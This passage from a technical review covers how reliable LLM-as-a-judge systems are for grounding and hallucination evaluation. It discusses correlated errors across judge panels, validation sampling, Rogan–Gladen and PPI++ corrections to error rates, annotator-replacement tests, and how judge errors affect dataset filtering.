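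Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the usual way on claims with their evidence, reached 96% accuracy with the full text and still gave the original verdict on 86% of claims after four deletions. It saw no training examples where "not enough info" was correct, so it may have stopped using that label. Deng and colleagues trained another copy that also saw claims with the evidence removed. This copy was about as accurate with the full text, but gave the original verdict on only 1% of claims after one deletion. High accuracy on ordinary test items is therefore poor evidence that a judge relies on the context.

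A context that contradicts the judge's knowledge is a harder test, because relying on memory then leads to the wrong label. Kochelka and colleagues' texts about false facts come close to this test. Kimi K3 was slightly less lenient on them than on texts about true facts. Developers can run a simple version by changing a date in both the context and the answer. The answer stays grounded, so any new rejection suggests the judge is using outside knowledge.

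### How much strictness varies

Judges can miss the same kinds of errors and still differ greatly in how many they miss. In *GSAR*, Kamelhar (2026) had a model write short summaries of evidence about FEVER claims and told it to include at least one supported claim, one plausible but unsupported inference and one confident overreach.

Each judge split the summaries into claims and labelled each claim grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or "complementary", meaning that it offered a compatible alternative view. A summary passed if its weighted score, which counted grounded and complementary claims in its favour, reached 0.80. In another condition, the judges assessed single FEVER claims.

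| Judge | Single claims passed | Flawed summaries passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 11.7% |

Each figure covers 1,000 claims, except that Gemini judged only 200 flawed summaries. Opus 4.7 passed the most single claims and the fewest flawed summaries, so a judge that is lenient on one task may be strict on another.

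Part of the gap comes from the "complementary" category. When Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell to 37% and Opus 4.7's to about 5%. GPT-5.4 also often labeled statements like "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, even in summaries that contained fabricated claims.

Nearly every flawed summary should fail under the strict rule, but under Kamelhar's rule a summary with five equally weighted claims can score 0.80 with one ungrounded claim. Without human labels, it is unclear which judge was closest to correct. Each judge's run also generated new summaries, so some of the difference between judges may come from the summaries themselves.

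### Why a panel needs independent errors

Suppose three judges each mislabel 20% of answers, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

If three judges each err on 20% of answers, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one judge. If they always err on the same answers, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and the two extra judges do not improve accuracy.

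Real panels usually fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the three judges always give the same verdict on a share ρ of answers and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then also ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.3% | 4.6% | 7.5% |
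| 0.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Even a modest correlation between judges' errors makes unanimous verdicts much less trustworthy. At a correlation of 0.4, the majority verdict is still more accurate than a single judge's, but a unanimous verdict is wrong about eight times as often as it would be if the errors were independent.

A panel can also do worse than each of its members. Suppose judges A and B are both wrong on 10% of answers, A and C on another 10%, and B and C on another 10%. Each judge is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time. The correlation between any two judges is 0.375, close to the 0.4 in the table, where the majority was wrong only 14.2% of the time. So the correlation alone doesn't determine how well a panel does.

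### How often judges are wrong together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the large test most similar to judging groundedness. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment is similar to support. The main test had 1,000 items, and the correct label for each was the one most of 100 people chose.

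The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

This is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's. It does not mean that two judges could replace the nine, and it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

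Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

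More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the overlap in judges' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 5% of items. The judges will then appear to be about 91% accurate, with a correlation of roughly 0.40 between their apparent errors. Most of the errors they appear to share would be correct judgments scored against wrong labels.

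Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge marked a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company or model family.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both chose the better answer, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The five best judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.46 but with people at only 0.28. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict but the human label differed. In 57% of those cases, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie.

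The two kappas aren't fully comparable, because careless human labels lower the judges' agreement with people without affecting their agreement with each other. Only one person labelled each pair, although another then reviewed the label.

Judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did, in 64.9% of comparisons against 60.2%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the gap in judgements of overall quality was 9.1 points. Longer answers often contain more useful content, so length may not be the cause. These judgements were also preferences between two answers, and a groundedness judge might react to length differently.

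*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between model judges and people, but on much weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how comprehensive its reasoning was compared with the court's.

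The judges agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41, but their ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgement. However, the students' own alpha was only 0.09, partly because nearly all their ratings were high. If we treat that figure as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The low correlations may therefore reflect noisy human ratings as much as the judges' errors.

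### Testing a panel for shared misses

Some pipelines send an answer to a person when the judges disagree, but this can't catch an error that all of them make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) estimate the risk of such errors from a labelled sample. They calculate how often each judge accepts a false claim and multiply the rates, which gives the share of false claims that all the judges would accept if their errors were independent. They then divide the share that all the judges actually accepted by this figure.

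The same calculation works for groundedness. If their errors were independent, three judges with false-pass rates of 30%, 25% and 20% would all pass the same unsupported answer 1.5% of the time, or three times in 200 unsupported answers. If all three pass 12 of the 200, the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is 4.

Zhou and Lin call a panel high-risk if this ratio is above 1.5, the average correlation between the judges' misses is above 0.15, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. They based these thresholds on early results, and a panel below them may still be unsafe.

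The study mainly tested three small open-weight models that judged short claims without any context, so this was not a groundedness task. The researchers made the false claims by changing a number or a name in true FEVER claims. Among errors that GPT-4o could detect, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of claims with a wrong number and 3.1% of claims with a wrong name. The ratio was 3.1 for wrong numbers and 18.1 for wrong names. A high ratio can therefore occur with a low rate of unanimous misses, so a developer needs to look at both.

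When the same judges also received trusted evidence, they never all accepted the same false claim in either set. These were easy cases, because the evidence directly contradicted the changed detail. On 190 false SciFact claims, unanimous acceptances fell from 10 to none, whether the judges saw a few key sentences or the whole abstract. This suggests that relying on memory causes many shared misses, and that good context can prevent them if the judges use it.

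Some correlation remained on SciFact, at 0.25 with the key sentences and 0.11 with the whole abstract. The longer context caused no visible harm, but the abstracts averaged only 274 tokens. Many groundedness judges read far longer documents, where relevant evidence may be harder to find.

Larger models also shared errors. Without context, a panel of two models of about 70 billion parameters and one of 27 billion unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false SciFact claims, about twice as many as the small panel.

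A panel also needs retesting when the kinds of error change. In one test, Zhou and Lin's method rated a panel low-risk on claims that contradicted themselves. When the test used claims with wrong numbers instead, the panel accepted about 43% of those claims by majority vote.

### When a panel is still useful

Using a panel can reduce a developer's risk of relying on a poor judge. In Kohli's main test, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for its average member. The best member scored 71.8%, but a developer would need labelled data to identify it. Developers who have such data may do better with one judge, since the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on Kohli's two other entailment datasets.

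Combining judges may improve groundedness judgments only slightly, since Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system did about as well as one model with a single prompt. Hossain and colleagues tried two voting methods that use judges' shared weaknesses to decide which verdicts to trust, but neither beat plain majority voting on eight LLM-AggreFact datasets.

Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but the weaker judges can outvote the stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. On RewardBench, a mixed panel of 11 judges scored 91.5%, while a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) scored 93.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%. The leading models were much less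 accurate on that dataset, so adding weaker judges did less harm.

Extra judges also don't increase the number of answers in a test. Ten judges voting on 100 answers produce 1,000 votes, but treating these as 1,000 independent observations makes a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, this mistake produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where the correct analysis did not.

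Disagreement within a panel can show where human review is most useful. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The panel was also wrong on about 251 of the other 681 items. Reviewing every item on which the judges disagreed would therefore uncover about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have to read 68% of the items.

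## Validating a judge and correcting its error rates

A developer needs human labels for some of the answers the judges scored to find errors that several judges share. The developer can also use these labels to measure how often a judge makes each kind of mistake and correct its reported pass rate. The correction is simple to calculate, but the corrected rate is often much less certain than it looks.

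### A validation procedure

The developer first writes down the criterion, including the rules for hard cases: whether a reader may use outside knowledge, whether simple sums count as supported, and whether one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The developer then holds constant everything that affects the label: the model version, the prompt, the decoding settings, the number of runs and the code that reads the verdict. The error rates will apply only to that combination.

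The answers used for validation should come from the data the judge will work on, with the same systems, kinds of question and document lengths. Results on a public benchmark are a poor substitute because a single judge's balanced accuracy can differ by 30 points between datasets.

At least two people then label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Hiding the verdict prevents the anchoring that may have raised agreement at TREC. The developer measures the annotators' agreement before they discuss the labels. If agreement is poor, the guidelines probably need work, and testing the judge against those labels would be premature.

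The developer tunes the prompt on one part of the labelled data and reports results on the other. All answers based on the same document should go into the same part, so that the judge isn't tested on material used for tuning. Reporting results on the tuning data would flatter the judge. Suppose that seven prompts are equally good and a developer tries each on 344 supported and 62 unsupported answers. Each measured balanced accuracy would typically be off by about 3 points, and the best of the seven would look about 4 points better than it is. (The gap is smaller if the prompts make the same mistakes.)

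The report should give sensitivity and specificity separately, each with a margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also recommends reporting Youden's J and the source of the calibration labels. If the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the saved answers without paying for more human labels.

### Finding enough unsupported answers

In a random sample of 400 answers, 10% of them unsupported, the 360 supported answers determine the judge's sensitivity and only the 40 unsupported ones determine its specificity. The 95% margin of error would then be ±0.04 for a sensitivity of 0.83 and ±0.14 for a specificity of 0.68. Halving the margin for specificity would take 1,600 labels with random sampling, but fewer with a sample chosen to contain a higher share of unsupported answers.

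Nobody knows which answers are unsupported before people label them, but the judge's verdicts are a useful guide. Suppose a judge has passed 860 of 1,000 answers and rejected 140, and people label 100 from each group:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Answers that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 94 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Judge rejected | 64 | 36 | 1.4 |

The sample contains 42 unsupported answers, about twice as many as a random sample of 200 would. But its raw error rates are wrong because rejected answers make up half of the sample and only 14% of the full set. The judge rejected 36 of the 42 unsupported answers, which would suggest a specificity of 0.86. Weighting each answer by the number it represents gives

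specificity = (36 × 1.4) / (36 × 1.4 + 6 × 8.6) = 0.49.

The same weights raise sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.90.

The six false passes strongly affect this estimate. If people had found only three, the weighted specificity would have been 0.66. Labelling more rejected answers would not help much, so extra labels should also go to passed answers that look suspicious, such as those a second judge rejects. But every answer needs some chance of being selected, or the sample can't represent the errors that both judges miss.

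### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges.

Let θ be the true share of supported answers and p the share that the judge passes. In these symbols, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate is

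p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge passes supported and unsupported answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about θ.

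In the FACTS Grounding test, GPT-4o with its chosen prompt had a sensitivity of 0.8285 and a specificity of 0.6774. Suppose it now passes 700 of 1,000 new answers. The corrected rate is

(0.70 + 0.6774 − 1) / (0.8285 + 0.6774 − 1) = 0.3774 / 0.5059 = 0.746.

As a check, if 746 of the answers are supported, the judge should pass about 618 of them and 82 of the 254 unsupported ones, for a total of 700.

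The raw rate is too low here because this judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly passes. If fewer than about 65% of the answers were supported, false passes would outnumber false rejections and the raw rate would be too high.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the pass rate on n new answers, the specificity from m₀ unsupported calibration answers, and the sensitivity from m₁ supported ones. Its variance is approximately

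[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

With 1,000 new answers and the 62 unsupported and 344 supported answers from the FACTS test, the three terms in the brackets are nearly equal, at 0.00021, 0.00023 and 0.00023. Dividing by J², about 0.256, nearly quadruples the variance and so nearly doubles the margin of error. The corrected estimate is 0.746 ± 0.10, whereas the usual formula gives ±0.03 for the uncorrected rate. That narrower interval, 0.67 to 0.73, doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

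Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples, mainly by adding one success and one failure to each set of calibration counts. Here the adjusted interval is about 0.64 to 0.84. In their simulations with a similar judge, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

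More labels would narrow the interval in the example only slowly:

| Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| None | ±0.100 |
| Judge 10,000 new answers instead of 1,000 | ±0.085 |
| Label 62 more unsupported answers | ±0.091 |
| Label 344 more supported answers | ±0.091 |
| Double both groups of labels | ±0.081 |
| Double both groups and judge 10,000 answers | ±0.061 |
| Use a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 | ±0.052 |

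Sixty-two more unsupported answers are worth as much as 344 more supported ones, which is another reason to oversample them. But a perfectly balanced sample isn't ideal either. If the 406 labels were split equally between the groups, the margin would still be ±0.10, because too few supported answers would remain to measure sensitivity well. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and then choosing the group sizes so that approximately

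m₀ = m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-rejection rate).

In the example, this would give about 150 unsupported and 256 supported answers, with a margin of ±0.096. Using a more accurate judge would reduce the margin far more than improving the split between the two groups.

These calculations also treat the measured error rates as representative. Jacovi and colleagues measured them while comparing seven prompts, so GPT-4o's results with the best-scoring prompt probably overstate its accuracy slightly.

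### When people should label the new answers instead

If people labelled 406 randomly chosen new answers, the developer could ignore the judge and report the share labelled as supported. At a true rate of 0.746, the margin of error would be ±0.042, less than half that of the corrected judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. Even with an unlimited supply of judge labels, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs both to be above about 0.85 when half of the answers are supported, and above about 0.93 when 90% are. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers, so the result depends heavily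 on the task.

The correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and wastes the direct evidence they provide about the share of supported answers. The advantage is that the calibration set can have a different share of supported answers from the new data. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets with 25% to 75% correct answers for a test set with 50%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but the share of correct answers among the human labels did not.

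### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to improve on them. PPI++, a later version, estimates the true rate as

θ = h + λ × (p_new − p_cal),

where h is the share of calibration answers that people found supported, p_cal is the share of the same answers that the judge passed, and p_new is the judge's pass rate on the answers that only it has labelled.

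Suppose people label a random 406 out of 1,406 new answers and find 76% supported. The judge passes 72% of the 406 labelled answers but only 70% of the other 1,000, so the labelled answers are probably slightly better than the rest, and the estimate should be lowered a little. With λ at 0.32, it becomes 0.76 + 0.32 × (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.754.

The value of λ depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. If they are unrelated, λ should be 0, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. The original PPI always uses 1, and so trusts a weak judge too much. For a judge with GPT-4o's error rates, the expected margins with 406 human labels and 1,000 other answers are:

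| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.042 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.096 |
| PPI | ±0.053 |
| PPI++ | ±0.039 |

With PPI++, adding the judge's 1,000 labels improves the estimate only about as much as adding 80 human labels would. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, its labels would improve the estimate as much as about 480 human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ when there are two labels, the samples are large and the calibration set is a random sample. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals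 from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. Those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time.

The judges may not have helped much even with PPI++, though. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide under the usual formula. Both judges were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts gave PPI++ little useful information.

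PPI++ needs a random sample of the answers whose rate the developer wants to estimate. If the developer has oversampled some of them, each label needs a weight, as in the earlier example. A calibration set from last year's system won't work, because that system's answers may have been better or worse than the new system's.

### Reusing error rates for another system

Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later system. This works only if those rates are the same on each system's answers.

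Small changes in those rates can change the corrected rate a great deal. In the earlier example, the corrected rate was 0.746. It would be 0.70 if GPT-4o's specificity on the new system were 0.60 instead of 0.68, and 0.88 if its sensitivity were 0.75 instead of 0.83. The margin of ±0.10 covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for either possibility.

Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice exam questions, which Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered with written reasoning. A judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge, and includes 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

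| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge labels | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma's raw score was too low. With shared error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by J. Qwen's J was about 0.38, so the correction widened a false gap of 13 points to 33.

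Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead, but its interval narrowly excluded the true lead. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and those probably favoured Gemma by chance.

Comparing J between systems can reveal this problem in biology, where the difference was clearly above chance. In maths, the 95% interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that error rates carry over from one system to the other, especially when the two systems are close.

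Raw scores can also give the right gap between two models by luck. In law, Mistral Large's labels put Gemma 2.5 points ahead, almost exactly the true lead of 2.6, but only because the errors in the two models' scores happened to cancel out. The labels put both models at about 70% accuracy, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

These judges assessed reasoning without a source, so the size of the effect may differ for groundedness, but the same problem seems to occur there. On the updated FACTS Grounding benchmark, o4-mini scored lower than a model with no grounded answers would be expected to score, given the judges' measured error rates. Correcting its score would therefore give an impossible groundedness rate of about −34%.

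A developer who wants to compare two systems should therefore label some answers from each. If that is too expensive, reporting the raw rates with a warning is better than applying another system's error rates and presenting the result as corrected.

### Deciding whether a judge can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests whether a judge is good enough to do an annotator's job by comparing it with each annotator in turn. A fixed accuracy cut-off is not enough to decide this, because annotators also disagree with each other.

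The test needs at least three people, who usually label 50 to 100 of the same items. For each item, the developer sets one annotator's label aside and checks whether that label or the judge's agrees better with the remaining ones. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_human the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that annotator if a statistical test shows that

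ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The developer repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

This test can be badly misleading for groundedness, because most answers are supported. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 answers, 90 supported and 10 unsupported. A program that always prints "supported" ties with each expert on 90 answers and loses on 10. Its ρ_judge is 0.90 and ρ_human is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the program counts as beating all three experts and passes the test.

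Calderon and colleagues noticed this problem in SummEval, where experts had given 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source. A small Mistral model passed the test on consistency, apparently because it also gave top marks to most summaries. To fix this, they weight the items so that each label counts equally. In the example, weighting raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.50, and the program fails. Anyone who uses the test for groundedness should use the weighted version.

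*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that works when different people have labelled different items. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if many random resamples show that the replacement increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than 10%. The "always supported" program would clearly fail, because it would lower alpha from 1.00 to about 0.47.

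In simulations with 200 items, this test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators and under 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. Tasks with only two labels need more items, so 100 may be too few for groundedness.

Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 with each judge's best prompt, though choosing the prompt on the same items inflates that figure. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on four other datasets, so passing on one task is little evidence that a judge will pass on another.

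Passing either test means only that a judge is about as good as another annotator from the same group, not that it is right. If the annotators overlook unsupported details, a judge that overlooks the same details will pass. Poor annotators also make both tests easier to pass. Omar and colleagues found that a judge guessing at random could pass when human agreement was below an alpha of 0.1, and they advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. Even when a judge passes, the rates it reports may still need correcting.

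### Answers without a single right label

All of these corrections compare the judge with one human label per answer, usually a majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) rightly objects that an ambiguous item may have no single correct label. In the worst case in its experiments, the usual way of validating judges selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by an alternative method.

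Suppose seven in ten careful readers would accept each of 100 borderline answers. A majority vote labels all 100 as supported. Measured against that vote, a judge that passes all of them scores 100% and a judge that passes 70 scores 70%. But if the developer wants to know how often a reader will find these answers grounded, the second judge's pass rate is correct and the first judge's is 30 points too high.

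For this purpose, the developer can keep every annotator's vote and use the share who accepted each answer as its human label. PPI++ still works with these labels because it only needs their average, and it then estimates how often readers accept an answer. Rogan–Gladen can't use these labels directly, because sensitivity and specificity require each answer to be labeled either supported or unsupported.

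Averaging the votes makes less sense when annotators disagree because the rules are unclear. The developer should then clarify the rules and have the annotators relabel those answers. For answers that remain ambiguous, the developer can calculate the groundedness rate twice, counting them first as supported and then as unsupported. In the collection that Seo and colleagues checked, about 9% of claims were ambiguous, so the two rates would differ by about nine points. Labelling more answers would not reduce this gap, which is almost as large as the margin of error in the GPT-4o example.

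## Filtering and labelling datasets with a judge

Correcting a judge's pass rate makes the overall estimate more accurate but doesn't change the individual labels. If a judge passes 75% of the answers in a collection and the correction raises the estimate to 85%, the developer still doesn't know which answers the judge mislabelled. This matters little for scoring a system, but a lot when the labels decide what goes into a dataset.

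Developers use judges to drop unsupported answers from training data, so that the next model doesn't learn to write them. They also use judges to screen benchmark questions and to label the examples that train or test hallucination detectors, which are usually smaller, cheaper models.

### What a filter leaves behind

With θ again as the true share of supported answers, the unsupported share of what a filter keeps is the false passes divided by everything the judge passes:

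u = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) / [sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)].

Suppose a developer filters the 344 supported and 62 unsupported answers in the FACTS Grounding test with GPT-4o and its chosen prompt. The judge keeps 285 supported answers and 20 unsupported ones, so the share of unsupported answers falls from 15% to about 7%. Of the 101 answers the judge discards, 59 were supported.

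If the collection had contained 500 supported and 500 unsupported answers, the same judge would have kept 414 of the supported ones and 161 of the unsupported ones. It would still have removed two-thirds of the unsupported answers, but 28% of the filtered set would have been unsupported. Only 86 of the 425 discarded answers would have been supported.

The formula is simpler in odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is unsupported by

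(1 − specificity) / sensitivity,

which is 0.39 for this judge. To get from 15% unsupported to 1%, a judge with the same sensitivity would need a false-pass rate below 5%, and GPT-4o's was 32%.

This ratio is also a good way to choose between judges for filtering. Here are the expected results for the same 406 answers with two other combinations of judge and prompt from the FACTS test:

| Filter | Supported answers kept | Unsupported answers kept | Unsupported share |
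|---|---|---|---|
| None | 344 | 62 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, chosen prompt | 285 | 20 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, strict prompt with a second check | 210 | 11 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one span at a time | 268 | 13 | 4.6% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the second check removes 75 more supported answers but only nine more unsupported ones. Claude's filtered set is much larger and has a slightly smaller share of unsupported answers. These differences are uncertain because the test included only 62 unsupported answers. For GPT-4o with the chosen prompt, the unsupported share could plausibly be from 4% to 9%.

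Running the same judge again would remove few of the remaining 20 unsupported answers, because the judge would repeat most of its mistakes. A different judge with the same error rates but independent errors would leave about six of them and 236 supported answers, so 2.7% of the answers left would be unsupported. Different judges make many of the same errors, so the real percentage would probably be higher.

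### Labels for hallucination detectors

False rejections do more damage when a developer is training a detector than when filtering training data, because the developer keeps the rejected answers as examples of unsupported text instead of discarding them. In the FACTS example, 7% of the answers labelled supported are unsupported, but 58% of those labelled unsupported are supported, so most of the detector's examples of unsupported text would be mislabelled. With 500 supported and 500 unsupported answers, these error rates would be 28% and 20%, so a collection for training detectors should contain plenty of unsupported answers.

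The same labels are a poor test of a detector, because a detector that copied all of the judge's mistakes would score 100%. A perfect detector would match the judge on only 327 of the 406 answers, or 81%, and would flag 42 of the 101 that the judge had labelled unsupported.

### Labels that follow the wrong criterion

Even an accurate groundedness judge produces bad labels if the dataset is meant to measure something other than groundedness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tests of factual correctness. Researchers often build such tests from trivia questions with short reference answers, and software labels a model's answers by comparing them with the references.

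One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This answer is factually correct but not faithful to the reference, which doesn't mention Victoria.

Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers, three each to 300 questions, written by three small open-weight models. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, checking outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator labelled 300 and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The first annotator judged 499 answers correct and found factual errors in the other 401.

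Seven judges then labelled the answers with two prompts. The faithfulness prompt counted any claim that the reference didn't support as a hallucination. The factual prompt counted only claims that contradicted the reference or got a specific detail wrong. These totals add up the published counts for the three answering models:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers rejected, factual prompt | Wrong answers passed, faithfulness prompt | Wrong answers passed, factual prompt |
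|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the correct answers. It labelled 778 of the 900 answers as hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would match 86% of its labels, while one that identified factual errors perfectly would match 57%.

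The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each criterion for GPT-5-mini. The two factual versions had kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 with the human labels, and the two faithfulness versions had 0.41 and 0.31, so the criterion made most of the difference.

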